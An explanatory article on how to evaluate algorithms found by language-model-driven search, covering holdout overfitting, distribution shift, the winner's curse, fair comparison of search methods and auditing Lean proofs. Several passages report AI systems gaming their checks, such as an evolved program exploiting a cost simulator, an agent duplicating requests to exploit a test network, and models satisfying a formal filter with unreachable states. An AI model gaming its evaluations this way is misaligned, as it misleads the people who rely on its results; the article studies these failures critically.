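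The trick works because a list that scores above 50% matches slightly more than half of the right answers, and a thousand of these small advantages add up. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes an attack of this kind on machine learning competitions. An evolutionary search isn't designed to do this, but it also keeps high-scoring programs and combines parts of them, so it can gradually fit its programs to the test in the same way.

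Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set amount. *The reusable holdout* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, proposes returning the score on the training data unless it differs noticeably from the holdout score, and adding random noise so that each answer reveals little about the holdout.

When a program generates the instances, an easier solution is to generate a new set for every final test. Real data is harder to replace. People also use up a holdout without noticing, for instance by checking it to decide when to stop a search or which run to publish.

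### When the inputs change

All of these bounds assume that the test instances and the future inputs come from the same distribution, so none of them applies if the distribution changes. Suppose a program averages 0.9 in testing, but 10% of the inputs in use are of a kind the test didn't include. Its average on those inputs could be anything from 0 to 1, so its overall average could be anything from 0.81 to 0.91. More test instances of the old kind wouldn't narrow this range.

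In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on bin packing. They used three existing systems to evolve rules on five lists of Weibull-distributed items, then tested the rules on lists with five other distributions. The table shows the percentage excess over the lower bound for lists of 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200.

| Item sizes | Best fit | EoH | ReEvo | PartEvo | RAISE |
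|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.72 | 5.18 | 5.47 | 3.85 | 1.95 |
| Normal | 2.80 | 6.31 | 6.54 | 5.06 | 2.91 |
| Lognormal | 1.91 | 1.32 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| Exponential | 0.30 | 5.30 | 3.01 | 2.24 | 0.31 |
| Triangular | 3.01 | 5.77 | 3.22 | 4.62 | 1.92 |
| Average | 1.95 | 4.78 | 3.79 | 3.32 | 1.67 |

All three systems beat best fit on lognormal sizes and lost to it on the other four distributions. A test on only one changed distribution could therefore have suggested that they were better or worse than best fit, depending on which distribution was chosen.

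The last column shows Liu and colleagues' own system, which also starts from five lists. Every few rounds, a second search changes the mix of item sizes, within a set distance of the originals, to find lists on which the current best rule does badly. It adds these lists to the set used to score later rules.

This clearly helped, but RAISE's lead over best fit is less certain. It beat best fit on only two of the five distributions. Liu and colleagues also tried four limits on how far the lists could change, and reported averages of 2.86%, 1.67%, 2.02% and 1.93% on the test distributions. Only two of these settings beat best fit, one of them barely. A fresh test of the chosen setting would show how much of its lead came from picking the best of four.

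In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly evolve programs that generate difficult instances alongside the heuristics that have to solve them. The resulting heuristics did better on instances outside the training distribution than heuristics from the same kind of search with fixed instances.

### The winner's curse

Random noise inflates the highest of many scores even when the evaluator works correctly. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1%. On average, the highest score will be about 3.2% too high, compared with about 1.5% for 10 candidates and about 4.9% for a million. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

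If the candidates differ in true merit, part of the winner's lead is real. When true merit varies as much as the noise does, about half of the lead is real on average. Measuring the winner again on fresh instances removes the exaggeration, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. Rerunning it on the old instances may not help. For example, a packing rule with no random steps gets exactly the same score each time, so the score still includes any luck it had with those instances.

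Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found the curse in searches for programs that organize several calls to a language model. The programs answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each search picked its best program on the 2024 questions, with three attempts at the full set, and the researchers then tested that program on the 2025 questions.

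Accuracy fell by more than 10% for the programs from every search method, but by only about 5% for a simple majority vote, in which the model answers each question several times and the most common answer counts. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that doesn't explain why the programs' accuracy fell more. The winning programs also scored lower than first measured when the researchers ran them ten more times on the same 2024 questions.

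Measuring every candidate precisely would have been too expensive, because bringing the standard deviation down to 0.5% would take more than 60 attempts per question. Gideoni and colleagues suggest giving every candidate a short test and then retesting the top 20% more thoroughly, which they estimate costs half as much as testing all of them thoroughly. A program chosen this way kept its advantage on the 2025 questions and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

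The mean can be misleading. In an example from the same paper, one program always gets 20% of the questions right, while another gets 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time. The second has the higher mean, 20.8%, but loses to the first in 90% of comparisons. Which one is better depends on whether the user can run the program several times and recognize the good result.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for reinforcement learning, in which software learns a task by trial and error. On a task where a robot arm has to pick up an object and place it, one evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three different seeds. The paper lists the mean, 964.7, as 141 times the baseline's mean of 6.8, but two of the three runs scored below the baseline's mean. The program sometimes learns a task that the baseline didn't learn, but three runs are too few to estimate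 how often.

The winner's curse probably affects these results as well. Li and colleagues fully tested five finalists for each task with three seeds, chose the one with the highest mean, and reported that mean. Retesting the chosen finalist with three new seeds would have given an unbiased figure.

### Comparing search methods

A claim that one search method is better than another needs more evidence than a claim about one program. Each run of a search is random, so the worse method may score higher if each is run only once.

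Oved and colleagues, whose study exposed the one-transaction schedule, ran three methods on five tasks with 40 seeds of 200 iterations each. They then calculated the best score that a researcher could expect from any smaller number of seeds. One task, Cloudcast, is to plan how to send data to several destinations in the cloud at low cost:

| Method | Expected score with one seed (thousandths) | Best of forty seeds (thousandths) |
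|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX ranks last with one seed and first with forty. This happens when a method has a low average score but varies widely between runs. Suppose one method always scores 5, while another scores 3 nine times out of ten and 10 the tenth time. With one seed each, the first usually scores higher, but with forty seeds the second has a 98.5% chance of reaching 10 at least once.

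The right-hand column has its own weakness, because each entry comes from a single program, the best the method found in all forty runs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvoX's best program on Cloudcast exploited the simulator so that it was charged only a fraction of the true cost. So EvoX's lead may be partly false.

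The ranking of methods also changed on the Heilbronn problem, whose evaluator does check its outputs properly. The task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve led with one seed and EvoX led with forty, but the final gap was less than 1%. These results are good evidence against ranking methods by one run, but weaker evidence that EvoX is the best choice for a large budget.

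The number of iterations per seed matters too. On PRISM, a task about allocating language models to processors, Oved and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a tenth of the full budget between seeds and iterations. The best split was 4 seeds of 196 iterations each for EvoX and 36 seeds of 22 iterations each for OpenEvolve. Any fixed number of iterations would therefore favour one method over the other.

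Two methods that produce the same number of candidates can differ greatly in cost. Evolutionary methods include earlier programs in every prompt, which makes the prompts longer and uses more tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Oved and colleagues found that one candidate from an evolutionary search cost about six times as much as one written from the task description alone. Comparing these methods with equal numbers of candidates therefore gives the evolutionary search about six times the budget.

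When the comparison was repeated at equal token cost, with exploits removed, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 combinations of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23–28%. These margins probably understate evolution's advantage, because the comparison stopped while its scores were still rising and sampling's had nearly levelled off. Evolution seems most useful when a good program can be improved many times in small steps.

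Gideoni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with two simple baselines. One asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The other shows the model earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 each, the first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second did so on six.

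The results show that, on a small budget, the extra machinery of an evolutionary system doesn't reliably produce better solutions than simple baselines, but this doesn't mean that simple methods can replace a large search. For the kissing number in eleven dimensions, both baselines found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve had found 593. ShinkaEvolve was also run only once per problem because of the cost, and the forty-seed study is a reason not to rely on a single run.

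The way people set up a problem can matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found its record packing of 26 circles in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On a problem from mathematical analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues described the problem in a way that allowed more functions, the baselines and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. If two methods use different prompts or formulations, a difference between their scores is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

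A weak baseline can also make a gain look large. Li and colleagues improved their own implementation of a standard learning algorithm on nine movement tasks, with a median gain of 20.1%. When they started from stronger open-source versions, the median gain on the same tasks was 2.6%. On a task with a simulated running animal, the program evolved from their own version scored 9,054, a gain of 78%, but this was still below the 11,002 that the open-source version scored before any evolution.

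### A test protocol

These studies suggest a sequence of tests for any program that comes out of a search:

1. Freeze the program. Write down the distribution, the measure and the smallest gain that would be useful before generating any test instances.
2. Run the program and its rivals on the same fresh instances, and report the average difference with a margin of error. If the result leads to changes in the program, draw a new set for the next test.
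3. Change the inputs deliberately. For bin packing, vary the length of the list, the range and shape of the item sizes, and the capacity of the bins. Look for the point at which the gain turns into a loss, such as the 90 items below which best fit beat FunSearch's rule.
4. Include strong baselines. These should include the best existing program and a simple rule tuned on the same data. A claim about a search method also needs independent sampling at the same token cost, with the same prompt.
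5. Repeat anything random with many seeds and publish every result. For a learning program, this means training it again. For a search method, it means running the whole search again.
6. Measure the program in real use, next to the one it is meant to replace.

The last step removes the need to guess what future inputs will look like. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres. Borg, the system that runs them, assigns jobs to machines with limited processing power and memory, which is a form of bin packing. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. This is stronger evidence of practical value than any benchmark score because the rule was measured on real jobs over a long period.

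A gain of 0.7% is hard to measure in a system that keeps changing. If new kinds of jobs on their own changed machine use by up to 2% in either direction over the same year, a before-and-after comparison could show anything from a 1.3% loss to a 2.7% gain. To separate the rule's effect from other changes, an operator can run the old and new rules at the same time on randomly chosen groups of machines, or switch between them at random times.

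Even a careful trial covers only the jobs that arrived while it was running. An operator who keeps a small group of machines on the old rule can see whether the gain lasts as the jobs change, and can switch back if it doesn't.

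## Proving that a found algorithm is correct or fast

Unlike a test, a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers can run the search first and then prove something about the winning algorithm, or they can make proof part of the search and keep only candidates that come with a proof. Proving afterwards lets the search try anything, but the winner may be a program that nobody can analyse. Requiring proofs throughout avoids this problem but favours algorithms that are easy to analyse, which aren't always the fastest.

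### A construction first, then a proof

AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets, which contain a full line in every direction, are an example of proving afterwards. With two coordinates in arithmetic modulo 3, a line has three points, which one finds by starting anywhere and adding the same step twice. There are four directions, because a step and its double trace the same line. The seven points 00, 01, 02, 10, 11, 12 and 20 form a Kakeya set:

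| Step | Line |
|---|---|
| 01 | 00, 01, 02 |
| 10 | 00, 10, 20 |
| 11 | 01, 12, 20 |
| 12 | 02, 11, 20 |

Four separate lines of three points each would need twelve points, but these lines share several. In three dimensions modulo 5, there are 31 directions and each line has five points. Lines that shared no points would need 155 points, but the whole space has only 125. AlphaEvolve's construction contains a line in every direction and uses 53 points.

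Georgiev and colleagues used Deep Think to prove that the construction works. AlphaProof turned the three-dimensional argument into a proof in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only after checking every step.

Deep Think's formula for the number of points, p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, can be checked separately. It gives 53 for p = 5 and 697 for p = 13, and a short program can build both sets and count their points. Each match is a real test of a formula derived from the construction, but a few matches would mean little for a formula fitted to the counts, since a cubic can pass through any four of them.

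For p = 7, the formula gives 128.5, which can't be a number of points, so the claim would be false without its condition that p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Counting points also doesn't show that a set has a line in every direction. The claim depends on the proof for this property and for all the primes nobody has tried.

The mathematicians had to check the four- and five-dimensional proofs by hand. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof because it involves elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1. The number of solutions modulo a prime changes irregularly from one prime to the next. This equation has 8 solutions modulo 5, 4 modulo 7 and 13 modulo 11.

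When a size depends on counts like these, a general theorem usually gives an estimate with an error term. Comparing the estimate with computed sizes is then a weaker test, because the effect of a small mistake can fall within the error term.

Sometimes the search supplies only the idea for a theorem. AlphaEvolve's construction for Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, inspired Terence Tao to write a separate paper.

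### Making proof part of the search

Lehre built a system that designs algorithms without ever measuring how fast they run. The algorithms look for the best string of n bits and can learn about the problem only through queries, each of which returns the score of one string. An algorithm's running time is the average number of queries, over its random choices, before it tries a best string. A bound on the running time has to hold for every instance of the problem.

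The system starts from random search, which needs up to about 2ⁿ queries, and asks a language model to improve on it in stages:

1. The model proposes an algorithm in plain English.
2. It writes the algorithm in Lean.
3. It proves that the algorithm passes several filters. For example, the algorithm must use randomness, react to the scores and differ from random search.
4. It defines a potential function, which measures how far the algorithm is from its goal. The potential is zero exactly when the algorithm is querying a best string.
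5. It proves drift bounds, which describe how quickly the potential falls on average.
6. A theorem in Lean turns the drift bounds into a limit on the average number of queries. This limit has to beat the one for the previous algorithm.

If Lean rejects a step, the model receives the error message and tries again. After repeated failures, the system returns to an earlier stage, because the design itself may be wrong.

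### How drift gives a running time

Suppose a process starts a counter at 6 and stops when the counter reaches 0. At each step, the counter falls by 1 with probability 1/2, rises by 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays the same. It therefore falls by 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per step on average. By the additive drift theorem, the process takes at most 6 ÷ 1/4 = 24 steps on average.

This is because the average total fall is at least 1/4 of the average number of steps. The total fall can't exceed 6, since the counter never goes below 0. The argument requires the average number of steps to be finite. Lehre's system ensures this by having the model prove that every step has some fixed chance, however small, of jumping straight to a best string.

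To spare the model some difficult probability theory, Lehre uses a simpler version with a potential between 0 and 1. The model chooses two numbers, ε and p, and proves three things about every step before the end:

- The potential falls by at least ε with probability at least p.
- It rises at all with probability at most p/2.
- It rises by more than ε with probability at most εp/4.

The falls contribute at least εp to the average. Small rises cancel at most εp/2 of this, and large rises cancel at most εp/4, because no rise can exceed 1. The potential therefore falls by at least εp/4 per step on average, and the algorithm needs at most 4/(εp) queries. With ε = 1/10 and p = 1/5, the limit is 200 queries.

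### What Lehre's runs produced

With Anthropic's strongest models, 12 of 15 runs across 8 classes of problem ended with a proved limit. In nine of those runs, the limit was polynomial (it grows like a fixed power of n) and the algorithm specified all its calculations.

The most striking result came from CycleUncover, a problem in which each bit stands for a vertex on a ring, but the order of the vertices is hidden. The goal is to select as many vertices as possible without selecting two neighbours. On a ring of 100 vertices, a valid selection scores 100 plus the number of vertices selected, and any other selection scores only the number selected.

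Lehre compares the result with a standard algorithm, the (1+1) EA, which keeps one string, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and accepts the new string if it scores at least as well. On 100 vertices, the algorithm almost always starts with some neighbouring vertices selected. Adding vertices then raises the score, so it ends up selecting all 100. A valid selection contains at most 50, so escaping requires flipping at least 50 bits at once, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10⁷⁰ per step. Lehre proves that the average number of queries grows exponentially with n.

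The model's algorithm first selects only two vertices at a time. The score is 2 if they are neighbours and 102 if they aren't. Starting from one vertex, the algorithm tries others at random until it finds a neighbour, gives the two vertices opposite colours, and continues around the ring. It then selects every vertex of one colour. The queries needed to find each neighbour grow roughly in proportion to n, and there are n vertices to colour, so the total grows like n².

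Lehre invented CycleUncover for this study, so the model couldn't have copied a published solution. But the problem is fairly easy for anyone who notices that a query can test a pair. There are only n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so testing all of them also takes on the order of n² queries. The exponential gap is therefore due in large part to how badly the (1+1) EA suits this problem.

Lehre also tried asking for an algorithm and its proof in a single stage. On CycleUncover, the model copied random search with minor changes and halved the proved running time by using the fact that there are two best solutions. On another problem, it chose the (1+1) EA and failed to prove any limit on its running time. This suggests that separate stages help, but the single-stage version also lacked the drift theorem, the tools for probability proofs and a list of common Lean mistakes, and Lehre reports only one such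 run for each problem.

### Can a formal specification replace testing?

Lehre concludes that specifications checked in Lean can replace empirical evaluation in algorithm discovery. The runs support this in one respect. The system found useful algorithms without scoring any of them on test instances, so there were no instances to overfit, and each limit holds for every n ≥ 3.

Proved limits can be a poor guide to choosing the fastest algorithm. In the LeadingOnes problem, the score is the number of correct bits before the first wrong one, counted in a hidden order. The model found a nearly optimal rule for how many bits to flip at each score. It proved a limit of 4(n + 1)(n + 2)² queries, which is about 4.2 million for n = 100.

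Lehre then added one standard inequality to the problem description. The model found an algorithm with the same rule and proved a limit of 4e(n + 1)(n + 2), or about 112,000 for n = 100. The two limits differ by a factor of 37 because the proofs differ. The true average is about 6,800, and a few simulated runs would have given a much better estimate of it than either limit.

Progress over several generations is hard to interpret because a proved limit can fall when the algorithms get faster or when the proofs get tighter. In a run on submodular minimization, which means minimizing a function with diminishing returns, the proved limit for n = 100 fell by a factor of about 300 over five generations. All five algorithms were of the same kind. The limits alone don't show how much each cause contributed to the gain.

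A formal specification can have gaps like those in an evaluator. An early version of Lehre's filter against random search accepted any state in which the algorithm would behave differently, so the model could satisfy it by adding states the algorithm would never reach. Lehre closed this gap by requiring that the state be reachable.

A proof that counts only queries can also miss slow computation between them. The vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, asks for the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. In one run, the model's algorithm used queries to find all the edges, worked out the best cover without further queries, and then submitted it. Lean accepted an upper limit on queries that grows like n³. But the algorithm's definition refers to a smallest cover without giving a practical way to find one. On a graph with 100 vertices, trying every set of vertices would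 mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ sets, and the query count would include none of that work.

Two of the 12 completed runs relied on free computation of this kind, and a third improved on random search only by a constant factor. All three passed every formal check, so Lehre had to read the algorithms to find this out. Specifications can therefore replace test scores as evidence that an algorithm meets the stated limit, but someone still has to judge whether the limit measures anything useful.

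It is often better to prove that an algorithm is correct and measure how fast it runs. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes a search for a faster version of an existing program and a proof that the two are equivalent. Suppose the original doubles every number in a list, stores the results and adds them up. A faster version adds the numbers first and doubles the total. For 3, 4 and 5, both return 24. They agree on every list of whole numbers because 2a + 2b + 2c = 2(a + b + c), and the same holds for lists of any length. A timer can then measure how much faster the new version is. If the original contains a mistake, though, the proof guarantees that the faster version has the same one.

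### From a design to a running program

A proof about an algorithm doesn't automatically apply to a program based on it, because the program may not match the algorithm exactly. Many programs find the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. This is correct for whole numbers in mathematics, but a common type of computer integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If the ends are 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion, their sum is too large and typically wraps round to −1,194,967,296, so the program puts the middle at −597,483,648.

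This difference matters in *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026), a study of consensus protocols. These protocols let several computers, called replicas, hold copies of the same data and agree on the order of changes, even when messages arrive late or some replicas crash. The researchers built AI-GREEMENT, a system in which a coding agent designs protocols, programs them and measures their response times. It also deliberately crashes replicas to see whether the others recover.

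The agent attempts a Lean proof only for the final protocol. The whole process took about 24 hours and cost about $200, and the proof used 91% of the tokens. The winning protocol, A-GREEMENT, cut average response times relative to the best alternative by 12.2% when half of the requests were writes and by 33.3% when 5% were writes. These figures are averages over six simulated networks with five or nine replicas.

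While preparing Lean models and proofs of earlier protocols for the agent to use, the system found four previously unreported faults in two published designs, EPaxos Revisited and Bodega. One fault affects an optional shortcut in Bodega:

1. A client asks to store the value 7 under a name that has no value yet.
2. All the replicas accept the request, but their replies to the leader, the replica that coordinates changes, are delayed.
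3. Another replica learns that a majority has accepted and returns 7 to a reader.
4. The next reader asks the leader, which hasn't yet received the replies, and learns that there is no value.

A single copy of the data could never produce these two answers in this order. Ordinary tests can easily miss the fault because it appears only when the messages arrive in a particular order. A proof has to cover every order, so an attempt to prove the protocol safe fails at this case. But a proof attempt can also fail because the model is wrong or the prover hasn't found the right argument, so it takes the concrete sequence of events to establish the fault.

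Another fault arises when Bodega's software retries a request. Suppose a client sets x to 1 but the confirmation is late. A second client reads the 1 and changes it to 2. The first client then retries, and the software gives the retry a new identifier, so the replicas treat it as a separate request and set x back to 1. A proof about a model in which every retry kept its identifier would not reveal this fault, because the model would not contain it.

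The same gap exists for A-GREEMENT. Its proof covers every possible run of a Lean model, and people have to check that the model matches the program. The proof is also limited to safety, which here means that clients never see inconsistent answers, and a protocol that never replied would meet that condition.

The proof also doesn't cover speed. The agent had learned to send each request twice over separate connections and use whichever copy arrived first. This helped because the test network delayed every message independently. If the delay is 0 or 20 milliseconds with equal probability, one message waits 10 milliseconds on average, but the faster of two waits only 5. On a real network, two messages sent together to the same place would usually have similar delays. Burgelin and colleagues noticed the trick when they inspected the code and removed it before the final measurements.

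Generating the model from the source code can bring a proof closer to the program. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, did this for encryption software written in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and AI agents write proofs about the translated code. The project has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

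The translation itself could contain mistakes. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) acknowledges this risk in another project that uses Aeneas. Its proofs are about the Lean version of each program, and separate tests compare that version's behaviour with the original. The proofs cover every input, but the evidence that the Lean version matches the Rust code comes partly from tests of selected inputs.

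### The compiled code of Signal

Google DeepMind went further in November 2026 by proving properties of machine code in a project on the Signal messaging app's encryption protocol, which WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. People designed this protocol without an algorithm search, but the method would apply equally to a program found by one.

The researchers examined a compiled version of libsignal, Signal's encryption library, for a common type of processor. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware) reports that AI agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions and memory. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning about the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the individual instructions. Because the proofs start from the compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler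 having translated the source correctly.

The work took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. To test the specifications, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system proved the altered code insecure in both cases. This rules out a specification so weak that any program would satisfy it, but two known bugs can't show that the specifications would exclude every serious bug.

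The result still depends on what the researchers assumed. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specification and the description of the machine at about 26,000 lines, all of which must be right for the proofs to mean what they should. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* lists several things the proofs leave out, including group chats, the use of several devices, and some protections against quantum computers. The researchers also did not verify the code for certain basic encryption functions, which they assumed to be secure.

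| Subject of the proof | Example | What still needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An abstract algorithm | Lehre's search algorithms | Any program that implements it |
| A model written separately | A-GREEMENT | The match between model and program |
| A model generated from source code | The Rust encryption software | The translation into Lean, and the compiler |
| Compiled code | Signal's encryption library | The description of the processor, and the assumed functions |

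In all four cases, someone also has to choose the right property to prove. The DeepMind researchers spent most of their effort on specifications, and they write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that team member Swarat Chaudhuri told Wired the team doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs. Human experts therefore reviewed every specification.

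### What a guarantee can leave out

A correct guarantee about the right program may still not answer a user's question. Worst-case limits, for example, do not reflect how often the worst case occurs. Heapsort, a classic method of sorting a list, never needs more than about 40 million comparisons for a million items. The simplest version of quicksort, another classic method, can need 500 billion, but it averages about 25 million when the items arrive in random order. On most lists, it needs fewer comparisons than heapsort despite its higher worst-case limit.

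Comparisons also account for only part of a program's running time. A modern processor can compare two numbers in less than a billionth of a second, but fetching a number from main memory may take a hundred times as long. A program that jumps around in memory can therefore be slower than one that performs more operations on neighbouring data. A bound on the number of operations doesn't account for this difference, and growth rates also omit constant factors.

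A proof may also miss requirements that nobody wrote into the specification. Suppose a program checks a password of six lower-case letters one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. One can prove that it accepts the right password and rejects all others. But the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess with more correct letters at the start. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the letters one by one, in at most 6 × 26 = 156 guesses, although there are about 309 million possible passwords. The proof remains correct because the specification includes no requirement about running time.

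On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for solving linear programs, which raises the question of practical speed on a larger scale. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

"Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps is at most a fixed power of the number of variables and limits, however many digits the numbers have. Earlier methods with a polynomial guarantee may need more steps when the numbers are longer. Similarly, finding 1/3 by repeatedly halving an interval takes about 33 halvings for ten decimal places and 66 for twenty, while dividing 1 by 3 takes one arithmetic step at any precision.

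OpenAI's release also included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes. Lean accepted the disproof, but that check doesn't cover the linear programming algorithm, which needs its own proof that it always finds an optimal solution within the stated number of steps.

Such a proof doesn't require a working solver, and it wouldn't show that one would be fast. If the number of steps grew like n⁸, a problem with n = 1,000 could take 10²⁴ steps, or more than 30,000 years at a trillion steps per second. The bound also counts an operation on 1,000-digit numbers as one step, even though a computer takes much longer to do it than the same operation on 10-digit numbers. The simplex method already solves many large problems quickly, although its usual versions have no polynomial guarantee. An airline that wanted to schedule its crews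 with the new algorithm would need to get an implementation and time it against existing solvers on its own schedules.

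## Checking a machine-written proof

The proofs about Signal's compiled code run to more than six million lines of Lean, and nobody will read them all. Nobody will read all of the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, which a mathematician and an AI system completed in November 2026. People can still rely on such proofs because Lean checks every step of the argument, leaving people to check that the theorem means what it is supposed to mean. This human check is much shorter but harder to automate.

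### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every mathematical statement is a type, the kind of label that programmers use to tell whole numbers from text. A proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

For example, this function proves that "A and B" implies "B and A":

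`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The function takes a pair called h and returns its second member followed by its first. Lean's kernel, which is unrelated to GPU kernels, computes the type of the result. The second member is a proof of B and the first is a proof of A, so the returned pair proves "B and A". Without the swap, the function would return a proof of "A and B", and the kernel would reject it for having the wrong type.

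People and language models seldom write these objects directly. They write commands called tactics, which might simplify an equation or split an argument into cases, and Lean builds the object from them. A tactic may contain a mistake and a model may write nonsense, but the kernel checks the finished object before Lean accepts the proof. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Similarly, a trusted proof checker checks the proofs that an untrusted SAT solver produces.

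This is why nobody needs to trust the author of the argument. But an author can still prove a different theorem from the one in the headline, assume something that needed proof, or interfere with the software that reports the result. An audit looks for all of these:

1. Read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and compare them with the claim in ordinary words.
2. Build the code on a machine that the author doesn't control.
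3. Confirm that no step is left unproved.
4. List the axioms, the statements that the proof takes for granted.
5. Export the proof and check it again with independent kernels.
6. Compare the proved theorem with a statement from a trusted source.

### Reading the statement

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. Subtracting one from another must still give a natural number, so subtraction stops at zero. In Lean, 5 − 3 is 2, but 3 − 5 is 0. This makes it possible to prove the following theorem:

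For every natural number n, n − (n + 1) = 0.

In ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1. The kernel correctly accepts the proof as valid, but the minus sign stands for a different operation from the one most readers expect.

A claim about an algorithm can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone wants to prove that a new program always takes exactly as many steps as an old one, and writes "new steps − old steps = 0". If the new program takes 5 steps and the old one takes 8, Lean's subtraction gives 0 and the equation holds. The theorem therefore shows only that the new program never takes more steps than the old one. Writing "new steps = old steps" would fix this, as would declaring the numbers to be integers, because 5 − 8 would then be −3.

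Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 7 / 2 is 3, and dividing by zero gives 0. A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its conditions. For instance, every natural number below 0 is provably both even and equal to 17, since there are no such numbers. A reader can catch many of these problems by evaluating the definitions on small inputs and finding at least one example that meets all the conditions.

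Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The flawed version also allows a, b and c to be 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempted proof of it. An AI system asked to settle it could disprove it in one line, and a careless press release might then announce that Fermat was wrong.

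In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code that proves less than the paper claims. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a weaker result. Anyone who sees the code next to the paper might wrongly assume that Lean has checked the conjecture. Xena counts about 38 such mismatches among the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so only someone who read the formal statements would know which ones it did cover.

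Reading a statement can take a lot of work. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math formalized in October 2026, needs about 5,600. Many of those lines define the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit into no regular family. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

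In that case, according to Xena, Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. However, a definition that was too broad could go unnoticed, because adding groups to the list only makes the theorem easier to prove.

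### Building the code and listing what it assumes

Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author first isolated the code in a sandbox, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete files while it builds. The computer then ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code built.

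Other people can repeat a build only if they use the same software versions. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a Lean project records the exact versions of Lean and of every library it needs.

A Lean proof can build successfully and still be incomplete. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and keep working on other parts. Lean then prints a warning and treats the step as proved. For example, a proof that a sorting program is correct might have a "sorry" at the step showing that the output contains the same items as the input. Without that step, a program that always returned an empty list would count as correct, since an empty list is in order. The scheduling evaluator missed the same fault when it accepted a schedule with only one transaction out of 100.

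Searching the files for "sorry" is a good start, but it is safer to have Lean list every axiom that the theorem depends on. A theorem with a gap anywhere in its proof shows an extra axiom named sorryAx. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses at most three axioms:

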